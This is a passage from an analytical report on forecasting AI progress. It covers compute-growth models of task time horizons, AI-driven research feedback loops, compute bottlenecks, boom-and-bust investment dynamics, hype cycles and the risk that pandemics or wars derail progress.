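Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, and ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant k sets the overall pace, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at the rate k × E^λ / A^β. If A grows too fast, the denominator outpaces the numerator and growth slows, and if A grows too slowly, growth speeds up. It settles where the two keep pace:

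growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate g, then:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The doubling time then rises from seven months to fourteen. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours to one month of work (about 167 hours) requires five doublings, which take just under three years at the old pace and nearly six at the new one.

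The derivation implies that models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for models whose size did not suit their amount of training data.

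This evidence is supportive but thin, because it comes from only two families, most of the time horizons are estimated from other tests, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the projected delay that a slowdown in compute causes for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which compute keeps close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. This slowdown is why the forecast date for one-month tasks at 50% reliability is 2033, a delay of four years. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one and so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown begins.

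The equation for algorithms includes compute but not researchers, so in this model a million automated researchers working for free would not speed up progress. This assumption rules out runaway software progress, in which AI systems keep improving AI methods without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and the 2033 forecast assumes no such runaway happens.

If the model also includes human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing by an estimated 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This doesn't account for AI agents, which could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does.

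### Whether budgets can keep growing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, has argued that training budgets must soon stop multiplying. He puts the largest training run of 2020 at around $5 million and says that spending grew about 300-fold over the next five years. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, equal to 86% of Stanford HAI's figure for global AI investment in 2025. A third would take the cost in 2035 above the world's yearly output.

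Kokotajlo expects progress to taper off after 2030 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. The model in the last section gives a rough idea of the size of the slowdown. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If budgets stopped growing and a dollar bought 35% more compute each year, the growth rate of compute would fall by four fifths, and the doubling time of the horizon would lengthen from seven months to about three years.

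Physical limits arrive at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) judged that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, but limited electricity and chip production make much larger runs difficult.

The main counter-argument is that AI can pay for its own growth. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate when Todd wrote in 2026. Growth has sped up partly because Anthropic, whose revenue is growing about tenfold a year, has become a larger share of the total. Rising revenue could postpone the ceiling by some years but can't remove it. At eightfold growth a year, a hypothetical $50 billion of revenue would become $3.2 trillion in two years.

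A ceiling on budgets would slow capability gains without reducing funding, so it would not count as a winter under the 50% definition. The reverse happened in 2022 and 2023, when funding fell but capability gains did not slow.

### When the output becomes an input

AI systems now help with AI research, which creates a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes one of its own inputs. A simple equation for such a loop is:

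dA/dt = A^p

A is the level of AI, and p determines how strongly that level affects the speed of further progress. Progress is a constant amount each year when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1.

To solve the equation for any other p, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. Starting from A = 1, this gives:

A = (1 + (1−p) × t)^(1/(1−p))

For p = 0.9 the formula becomes (1 + 0.1t)^10, and for p = 1.1 it becomes (1 − 0.1t)^(−10). For p = 1, A is e^t.

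| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |

With p = 1.1, the formula reaches infinity after ten years. No real quantity does that, so some limit outside the equation must slow growth before then.

After one year, the other two cases differ from the middle one by at most about 6%, far less than the error in a typical measurement of AI capability. The p = 1.1 case takes more than three years to reach twice the level of the p = 1 case. Data that fit all three cases today are therefore compatible with very different levels of AI in five or eight years.

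This also makes averages misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to p = 0.9, 40% to p = 1 and 20% to p = 1.1. The average forecast for year eight is about 2 million, nearly all of it from the least likely case, even though the outcome has an 80% chance of being below 3,000. It is better to report the chance of passing particular levels.

The value of p depends on the same quantities as the compute model. Suppose AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is proportional to A, and compute is fixed. If α is the share of labour, as opposed to compute, in producing new algorithms, then:

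p = 1 − β + αλ

So p is above 1 only if α × (λ/β) is above 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. Their product is 0.64, so the loop would slow down unless compute kept growing. If compute did not matter, α would be 1 and the product would be 0.95, close enough to 1 that a small error in the estimate could mean the true value is above 1.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

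The clearest published figures on the use of agents in research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record that month. But the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. People still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

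Agents had improved further by October, when they completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights how uneven the results were, with agents succeeding at 79% of the checks on training runs but failing at 75% of the work on code that serves models to users.

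To see why this unevenness matters, suppose, as an idealisation, that agents instantly finish 46% of a researcher's work and do none of the rest. The researcher then needs 54% of the former time and so works 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. At 90% the researcher would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so steady progress in automation could produce a late and sudden acceleration in research. The 1.85 figure is almost certainly too high for OpenAI today, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and then spend time checking the results.

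Google DeepMind's own assessment was less dramatic. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the recent gains. Both statements can be true, because AI may do a lot of useful work that would otherwise have needed more people without changing the pace at which models improve. If they conflict, the formal assessment deserves more weight than the interview.

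The evidence for a real acceleration is strongest at Anthropic. METR estimates that the pace of model improvement there has roughly doubled since October 2025 (1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

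If that is right, progress at Anthropic no longer tracks the growth of training compute, a possibility the compute-slowdown model does not allow for. Compute for experiments might still explain some of the gap, but Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to judge.

Cotra explains that doubling overall progress takes far more than double the research labour. Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour at the start, and she raises it to about ten times for today because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up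 of about twelve times.

Other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If code accounted for a third of the value of research and the other activities did not speed up, eight times the code would only double research output (8^(1/3) = 2).

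The pace at Anthropic over the next year will be better evidence about p than the speed-up so far. Because ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. A slowdown would suggest that the feedback loop is weak, while a second doubling without much more compute would be strong evidence that p is above 1.

### Whether compute limits the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, interviewed AI researchers about how far advanced AI could speed up their field. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

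The disagreement is about how well labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula in which a number ρ sets how easily one input replaces another. With equal weights:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, the two inputs multiply. As ρ becomes more negative, the scarcer one matters more. The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

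| Value of ρ | 20% more labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.5% more | 3.2 times | No limit |
| −0.5 | 9.3% more | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 9.1% more | 1.8 times | 2 times |

A company that adds 20% more staff gets nearly the same result in all these cases, so we can't tell from ordinary hiring which one is right. With vast numbers of AI researchers, though, research speed could at most double, at most quadruple or increase without limit, depending on which of the three values is correct.

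Past growth in compute and staff is a good argument against a very tight compute bottleneck. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while Whitfill and colleagues cite 1.6-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff. At those rates, compute per researcher would have risen about 60-fold over four years. If compute was the scarce input at the start, labour should be the scarce input by now, and extra AI labour should be very useful.

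*The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, published by Epoch AI, suggests that a handful of innovations whose benefits increase with the size of the training run may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Researchers can't find or test such innovations with the little compute that small models need. Useful experiments may therefore have grown along with the supply of compute, so a larger supply may not allow many more of them per researcher, which would make a runaway less likely. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes a runaway more likely.

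Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the objection that ideas get harder to find, so a fixed supply of chips would eventually fail to sustain fast progress. It concludes that compute has a good chance of not slowing a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. If so, compute would still limit progress eventually, but too late to prevent a very large burst. A forecaster should probably give substantial weight both to a modest speed-up that compute soon caps and to a speed-up that continues for several years.

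### Smooth trends whose causes keep changing

People who extended a curve have often forecast better than those who studied its causes. METR's time horizon kept doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, although the growth came first from larger training runs and later increasingly from teaching models to reason. Chess programs kept getting stronger through the AI winter that began in 1987. Someone who lists the known causes of progress can usually see where each will run out but not which inventions will replace them, so on this view a detailed model mainly adds slowdowns that won't happen.

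Part of the smoothness is arithmetic. Suppose ten sources of progress each add 0.1 a year to the logarithm of capability, with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the size of the contribution. If the sources are independent, their total is 1.0 a year with a standard deviation of 0.16, only about a sixth of the total. If one source stops contributing, the expected total falls by only a tenth.

Developers also shift resources when something blocks them. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most advanced model. Over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. OpenAI found that other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so the total barely changed. This was only one week at one company, and compute use is not a measure of progress, but it shows how a local bottleneck can fail to show up in the total.

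The averaging works much less well when the sources share a cause. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard deviation of the total in the example rises from 0.16 to 0.37. Growing budgets have been a shared cause throughout METR's record, so its smoothness is little evidence of what would happen if budgets stopped growing. Similarly, Spain's economy grew every year from 1994 to 2008, through many changes in what Spaniards made and sold. Then credit became scarce, and the economy did not regain its 2008 size until 2017.

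For a forecast one or two years ahead, extrapolating the trend is hard to improve on, because chips already on order will support much of the growth and even the feedback scenarios will have barely diverged by then. For five years or more, it is safer to forecast budgets first and then work out the rate of progress each budget would support.

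## How investment and linked technologies can produce irregular booms and busts

AI budgets are hard to forecast partly because they depend on past budgets. Investment pays for new capacity, sales from that capacity attract more investment, and capacity can then outgrow demand. Roman and Bertolotti (2025), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, modelled this loop mathematically and showed that booms and busts can occur without an outside cause. They started with technologies that help one another grow, then modelled the market for a single product, and then linked many such markets.

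### Technologies that stall and restart one another

The model has ten technologies, each with links to five others. Technology i has a level y_i, which can stand for its performance, its output or the demand for it. The level follows an S-curve towards a ceiling u_i:

dy_i/dt = r × y_i × (1 − y_i/u_i)

This is the logistic curve with initial growth rate r, except that its ceiling can rise:

du_i/dt = σ × max(0, sum of (y_k − y_i) over the linked technologies k)

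The strength of the links is σ. A technology's ceiling rises when its neighbours are, on balance, ahead of it, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose σ is 0.01 and a technology has stalled at its ceiling of 100. If its five neighbours all reach 120, the gaps add up to 100, so the ceiling starts rising by 1 per time unit and growth resumes.

Roman and Bertolotti compare this with microprocessors. Clock speeds levelled off, but chips with several cores allowed growth to continue.

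In this model, technologies with a high growth rate and weak links stagnated sooner, and at a lower level, than technologies with a low growth rate and strong links. This is probably because fast-growing technologies soon reach their ceilings, which closes the gaps between them, and the ceilings rise only when there are gaps. Roman and Bertolotti compare the fast case to companies that guard their patents and the slow case to universities, but this is an interpretation, since the equations don't represent companies or universities.

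### A single market that settles or cycles

The market for one product has a supply x, an unmet demand y and an investment z:

dx/dt = b × z − d × x

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u) − α × x × y

dz/dt = α × x × y − c × z

Investment creates supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Demand grows back towards the market's capacity u. Sales equal α × x × y, so they require both supply and demand. Each sale reduces unmet demand and attracts new investment, and investment fades at rate c. Biologists use similar equations for predators and prey.

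Roman and Bertolotti call α the investment rate, but it also sets how quickly supply satisfies demand. Using one number for both is harmless because the second role only changes the units of supply and investment.

They set b to 0.025, c and d to 0.05, r to 0.01 and u to 100. If nothing is changing, y must equal cd/(bα), which is 0.1/α with these values.

| Investment rate α | What the market does |
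|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Supply dies out and unmet demand stays at 100 |
| 0.002 | Settles with unmet demand at 50 |
| 0.004 | Settles with unmet demand at 25 |
| Above about 0.005 | Never settles, and repeats the same cycle of boom and bust |

The critical rate, 0.00508 before rounding, means little outside the model, but it can be converted into the number of new units of investment that each unit leads to. A unit of investment fades by 5% per time unit, so it lasts 20 time units on average and creates 20 × 0.025, or 0.5, units of supply. That supply also lasts 20 time units on average. If unmet demand is at its ceiling of 100, the supply attracts 0.5 × 20 × 100 × α, or 1,000α, units of new investment. Each unit of investment therefore just replaces itself at a rate of 0.001 and leads to about five new units at the critical rate. Under Roman and Bertolotti's formula for the critical rate,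 this number is above five whatever values the other parameters have.

The cycles come from delay, because investment made during the boom keeps adding supply after unmet demand has started to fall. Just above the critical rate, unmet demand peaks about a quarter of a cycle before supply does, and investment peaks only slightly before supply. One cycle takes about 450 time units.

### Joining the markets together

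In the combined model, each technology has its own supply, demand and investment. Its capacity u_i is no longer fixed but rises with demand for linked technologies, by the same rule as before.

With α and σ both at 0.001, demand overshoots and then settles. Raising σ alone to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts across the network, even though α is only a fifth of the critical rate for a single market. In an earlier abstract, Roman and Bertolotti's *Diffusion of technological innovation on networks leads to chaotic boom-bust cycles*, the technologies rise and fall together at first and only later become irregular.

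Links may matter so much because they can raise a market's capacity. In the formula for a single market, the critical rate is about 0.508/u, where u is capacity. If links raise capacity from 100 to 508, the critical rate falls from about 0.005 to 0.001. A market can therefore become unstable just by growing, even if investors respond to sales as before. In the irregular regime, capacity keeps rising, and each boom and bust is generally larger than the last.

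The result also holds for other network shapes. Networks where a few technologies have most of the links become unstable at lower values of α or σ, because these hubs spread and amplify local booms.

### How quickly small errors grow

Roman and Bertolotti ran the combined model twice, with starting demand differing by only 0.01. The two runs soon separated. This is chaos, the behaviour of a system with fixed rules in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast they grow:

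gap after time t = starting gap × e^(λt)

They estimated λ at about 0.001. A gap then grows tenfold every ln(10)/0.001, or roughly 2,300, time units.

| Error in starting demand | Time until the error reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,600 |
| 0.001 | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 9,200 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds 2,300 time units of foresight, so measuring a hundred times more accurately only doubles the time in the first row. The formula stops working once the gap is as large as the booms.

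Despite the chaos, someone who knew the equations and all the parameters exactly could probably forecast the next bust. If cycles in the network take about as long as in a single market, an error takes five cycles to grow tenfold. Larger swings take longer, so the true number of cycles is probably lower. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the parameters, and near the critical rate, a 10% error in α can change whether the model predicts that a market ever settles.

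### Whether the model describes AI

Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to any real industry. Converting model time into years shows that they are far off for AI. By the usual dates, AI winters began 13 years apart. If those 13 years are one cycle of 450 time units, a time unit lasts about 11 days and half of all supply wears out within five months, which is far too fast for data centres. If supply instead wears out at 20% a year, a time unit lasts three months and a cycle takes more than a century.

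Other parameter values would give a more believable result. If supply and investment both fade at 20% a year and demand can grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, a cycle just above the critical rate takes about 25 years. So the equations could still describe AI, but no one can use them to predict dates without measuring the parameters.

Roman and Bertolotti mainly compare the model with real data on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that people trade online. They used 6.1 million transactions from June 2017 to April 2021, with the number of trades as a proxy for demand. The booms and busts look similar to the model's, but the comparison is only visual. News, fashion and cryptocurrency prices could produce an equally irregular record without any chaos. The data also end before the NFT market crashed in 2022.

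A more serious mismatch is that demand in the simulations eventually collapses to zero, while AI has recovered from every winter so far. EconoFact points out that earlier waves of technology also had busts and still became foundational.

The equations as printed don't allow a permanent collapse. When demand is near zero, sales stop, supply wears out, and demand then grows again by about 1% per time unit. Starting from 0.0001, it would be back at 100 after roughly 1,400 time units. The reported collapse is therefore probably either a very long slump or the result of a computer treating a tiny number as zero, so it isn't a reason to expect that AI would never recover.

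The model also fits past events a little too easily. Roman and Bertolotti attribute the AI winter of the 1980s partly to weak links, because a few firms and laboratories did most of the research, but they attribute the NFT busts to high investment or strong links. They also recommend more sharing between fields, which prolongs growth in the model without markets but causes busts in the combined model. They partly address this conflict by arguing that open standards spread links evenly instead of concentrating them on hubs.

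### What it would take to calibrate the model

A forecaster would need quarterly figures for each linked industry, such as chips, data centres, AI models and the applications built on them. They could use installed computing capacity to measure supply and capital spending to measure investment. Unmet demand is harder to observe, but order backlogs, waiting times and chip rental prices give some indication of it.

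The links between technologies are the hardest part to model. A technology's capacity rises only when its neighbours are ahead of it, so someone has to decide whether chips are "ahead" of applications, even though no common unit measures both.

There is also too little data to fit the combined model, which has six shared parameters and forty starting values, while Stanford HAI's investment series has 13 yearly figures. Even with better data, a good fit to the past would prove little, because a model this flexible can fit many histories. A fairer test would be to fit it to data up to 2023 and see whether it predicted the next two years better than a straight line.

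### The hype cycle

The best-known model of boom and bust in technology is the hype cycle, from the research and advisory company Gartner. Interest in a new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. According to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), Gartner publishes about 100 hype cycle charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies.

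Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the curve as the sum of a bell-shaped curve for expectations and an S-curve for technical maturity. There is a trough only if expectations fall faster than maturity rises. Suppose expectations drop from 80 to 30 in a year, and maturity starts at 20. If maturity rises to 35, the total falls from 100 to 65, but if it rises to 75, the total increases to 105 and there is no trough. Fast technical progress could therefore hide a collapse in expectations. How the two curves affect each other is still poorly understood.

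The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle is weak. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. They checked three of them, including tidal and solar power, against counts of news articles and online searches, and strongly criticised the method. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had had little success verifying the cycle. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

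AI as a whole has recovered from downturns more than once, but Pitkäranta and Hyvönen see its history as many overlapping hype cycles for individual techniques. On this view, the field can recover while a particular technique, such as expert systems, does not. Software agents have been through several cycles. In 1996 one enthusiast warned that companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", and three years later the same researcher co-wrote an article saying that expectations had been too high. Agents are now popular again.

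People also disagree about where a technology is on the curve. Senator wrote that generative AI was just approaching the peak, while Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* puts it in the trough. Neither claim can be shown wrong, because the phases have no agreed measurements or fixed lengths.

Gartner's separate numerical predictions are easier to check. Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Those cancellations could look like disillusionment even while the number of projects grows. If companies start three times as many projects and cancel 40% of them, they still end up with 1.8 times as many as before.

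*Modeling Hype* describes the evidence for hype cycles as mixed, but shows that feedback can produce them in simulations. Media attention inflates expectations, disappointing performance slows adoption, and adoption recovers as the technology improves. This pattern fits AI's history better than a final collapse. The depth and timing of the slump depend strongly on how the media respond, how slowly expectations adjust and how fast developers learn, all of which are hard to measure in advance.

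### Busts with other causes

Many historians attribute busts to the technology's limitations. Senator adds that expert systems, besides their known faults, often handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses perfectly would not have saved doctors much time, because they spend little of their time on diagnosis. By this explanation, the 1980s boom would have ended even if investors had been more cautious, though perhaps later and less painfully.

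Outside events are another explanation of AI winters, and a strong one for the funding cuts of the 1970s. Roman and Bertolotti accept that past winters also had non-economic causes, and present their model as a complement to explanations based on those causes.

Busts often have both technical and financial causes. Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, expects the US boom in AI infrastructure to end sooner rather than later. He says companies are betting that ever more data and chips will lead to superintelligence and that the profits will repay the cost. If the technology falls short, that technical limit would set off the bust, and the amount of overinvestment would determine its size.

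The order of events can help distinguish these causes. If a bust comes from overinvestment, unmet demand should shrink while new capacity is still opening, and existing customers should keep using what they bought. If the technology has disappointed, customers should stop renewing first. After an outside shock, investment in unrelated industries should fall at about the same time.

### Conditions to watch

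Based on the model, possible warning signs include investment that responds more and more strongly to sales, and an order backlog that shrinks while companies are still adding capacity. Another is a few companies becoming the main customers, suppliers and investors of all the others, since such hubs make the network less stable.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compared 58 technologies, some with bubbles and some without, so their conditions for a bubble are better tested. Bubbles are more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when investors can buy shares in companies that work only on that technology, when the technology makes a good story, and when many of the investors are new to the market. A forecaster can check all four conditions without estimating any parameters, though whether a technology makes a good story is subjective.

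Statistical tests for bubbles in share prices are less dependable than they look. Most search for explosive price growth, but prices can also grow this way when a new technology quickly improves a company's real prospects, and prices alone don't show which is happening. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, studied the dot-com and AI booms and found that the most widely used test can be badly distorted and detect bubbles where there are none.

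Forecasters cannot tell from any of these conditions when a crash will come. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932. Radio probably had a good story and an uncertain business model throughout that rise. An investor who noticed this in 1927 would have been right to worry, but could not have known that the crash was two years away.

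## How pandemics, wars and depressions could halt or reverse progress

A pandemic, a war or a depression could stop AI progress even if the technology and its investors showed no warning signs of a crash. A derailment is an outside event like these that delays progress past the forecast date. Few such events have happened in the 70 years since AI research began, so it makes sense to start with patent studies, which go back further.

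### Patents after six pandemics

Wang, Zhang and Verousis (2021), in *The Road to Economic Recovery*, used patents in the G7 countries from 1900 to 2012 to study innovation after the start of each pandemic that killed at least 100,000 people. They concluded that pandemics disrupt innovation for about seven years. Most of the damage was in information and communication technology, while manufacturing and construction hardly suffered. If the same were true of AI, a pandemic that began in 2027 could hold the field back until 2034.

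For each gap from one to fifteen years, they estimated how much patent growth differed between years when a pandemic started and other years. The table converts some of their estimates from logarithms to percentages.

| Years after the start | Estimate (logarithm) | Standard error | Difference in patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.12 | 0.04 | +13% |
| 4 | +0.28 | 0.16 | +32% |
| 6 | −0.32 | 0.26 | −27% |
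| 7 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −45% |
| 8 | +0.42 | 0.15 | +52% |
| 15 | +0.68 | 0.27 | +97% |

Patents fall below normal only in years six and seven, and neither estimate is twice its standard error, so chance could easily have produced both. Taken literally, the figures also imply that patents nearly triple between the seventh year and the eighth, which is faster than any country's research recovers.

Only six pandemics qualified: encephalitis lethargica from 1915, the 1918 flu, the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS from 1981 and swine flu in 2009. The data end three years after swine flu began, so the estimates for years six and seven come from the other five pandemics. Having seven countries doesn't add much evidence, because each pandemic reached all of them at about the same time.

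Wang and colleagues did not control for wars or recessions, so their method attributes the effects of two slumps to pandemics. Several of these countries were in a post-war slump in 1921, six years after 1915. The recession that followed the first oil shock came in 1974 and 1975, six and seven years after 1968.

Some of Wang and colleagues' alternative calculations give statistically stronger results. When they assigned each patent to its owner's home country, the estimated fall in year seven was 78% and highly significant. But a real fall of that size across the industrial world would be well known in economic history. The estimate more likely reflects gaps in the ownership records, since about 31% of the patents don't give the applicant's nationality.

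A delayed effect is still plausible, because research that began before a pandemic keeps producing patents for several years. But the study is too weak to justify assuming a seven-year delay. For much of the period, "information and communication" also included radio and telephones.

### Fifty American cities in 1918

*Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2020) used a stronger method and found a more encouraging result. It compared 50 large US cities during the 1918 flu. Each city closed schools, banned gatherings or quarantined the sick for a total of 28 to 170 days, and about a third kept their restrictions for more than 90 days.

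Before the pandemic, patenting followed similar trends in both groups of cities. During the pandemic, from September 1918 to March 1919, the two groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, patenting in the cities with long restrictions was 7–12% higher relative to the others than before the pandemic. The gain was about 20% for patents with several inventors and 6% for those with one. Berkes and colleagues suggest that restrictions reduced uncertainty and kept firms and research teams intact, though they could not test this directly with their data.

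All 50 cities had the flu, so comparing them can't show how the pandemic itself affected patenting. Suppose every city would have produced 100 patents without it. If cities with short restrictions produced 80 and those with long restrictions produced 88, the comparison would show a 10% gain even though patenting fell in every city. It would show the same gain if the figures were 110 and 121, when patenting rose in every city.

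The two patent studies are therefore compatible, because Wang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a pandemic, while Berkes and colleagues measured the effect of keeping restrictions in place for longer during one. The second study is good evidence that restrictions on social contact need not stop invention. Berkes and colleagues are cautious about applying it to COVID-19, because the restrictions of 1918 were shorter and less extensive, and the most common kind, school closures, probably did little to keep inventors apart.

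### What COVID-19 did to AI

AI funding grew during COVID-19, the only large pandemic so far to strike during a deep-learning boom. According to Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), global investment in AI rose by 40% in 2020, compared with about 12% the year before. In a McKinsey survey, about half of companies said the pandemic had not affected their AI investment, and 27% said it had led them to invest more. But the number of AI jobs advertised in the United States fell from about 325,000 to 300,000.

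Research output rose as well. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 34.5% more AI journal papers in 2020 than in 2019, after growth of 19.6% the year before. Many of those papers must have reported work from before the pandemic. Attendance at nine conferences almost doubled, but most had moved online, where attending is cheap. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) found that scientists published more papers overall in 2020, even excluding those on COVID-19. But scientists who did not work on the disease published about as many articles each as in 2019, or slightly fewer.

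*Resilience and Ingenuity* (Fink, Ménière and colleagues, 2022) reports that patent filings around the world dipped for only weeks or months after March 2020. The fall was milder than after the dotcom crash or the 2008 financial crisis, and patenting of digital technology grew. *Innovation in times of Covid-19* (Heinrich and Yang, 2023) reports a slight drop in US applications during the pandemic's first year and lists computing among the fields that suffered. The difference may be geographical, since China and South Korea accounted for much of the growth in digital patents.

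The pandemic affected chips more seriously. By 2021, the typical buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, so a closure of two or three weeks at a chip plant abroad could shut an American factory. But demand was a large part of the problem. Buyers wanted up to 17% more chips than in 2019, while chip plants were already running at over 90% of capacity. Chip sales grew 6.8% in 2020 and 26.2% in 2021, according to Reuters' *Global chip sales hit record in 2021, will grow 8.8% in 2022* (2022). The worst shortages were in older types of chip for cars and medical devices, rather than the advanced processors that AI developers use.

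Data centres suddenly had many more users. Daily meeting time on Microsoft Teams rose from 900 million minutes in mid-March 2020 to 2.7 billion two weeks later, according to Data Center Frontier's *More Servers, Around the Clock*. At about the same time, factory problems in China and Southeast Asia interrupted deliveries of some data-centre hardware. Microsoft said at the end of April that the supply problems had largely begun to clear up late in the first quarter.

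In mid-2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. METR's time-horizon series has too few models from the period to rule out a delay of a few months, but progress clearly did not halt for long.

COVID-19 killed roughly a tenth as large a share of humanity as the 1918 flu, governments spent heavily to keep companies in business, and AI researchers could work from home. It is therefore a poor guide to how a pandemic that killed many engineers or closed the most advanced chip plants for a year would affect AI progress.

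### From a yearly risk to a missed date

To include a catastrophe in a forecast, a forecaster needs its yearly rate, the chance that it happens during the period, the chance that it then delays the milestone past the date, and the length of the delay. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay contest entry, estimates most of these. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a person. It puts the chance of avoiding derailment over 20 years at 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for depression, which multiply to about a 60% chance of avoiding all three.

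For natural pandemics, they started from a 1% yearly risk of one as severe as the 1918 flu, which gives an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of at least one in 20 years. They thought most such pandemics would not delay the milestone past 2043, and put the chance of derailment by a natural pandemic at 5%. This implies that about 28% of severe natural pandemics would delay the milestone past 2043.

Over five years, the chance of such a pandemic is only 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The table shows their other estimates recalculated for five years in the same way, assuming a constant yearly risk and the same chance that each event causes a delay.

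| Event | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 5 years | Chance that it causes a miss | Derailment in 20 years | Derailment in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 12% | 75% | 30% | 9% |
| Natural pandemic on the scale of 1918 | 18% | 4.9% | 28% | 5% | 1.4% |
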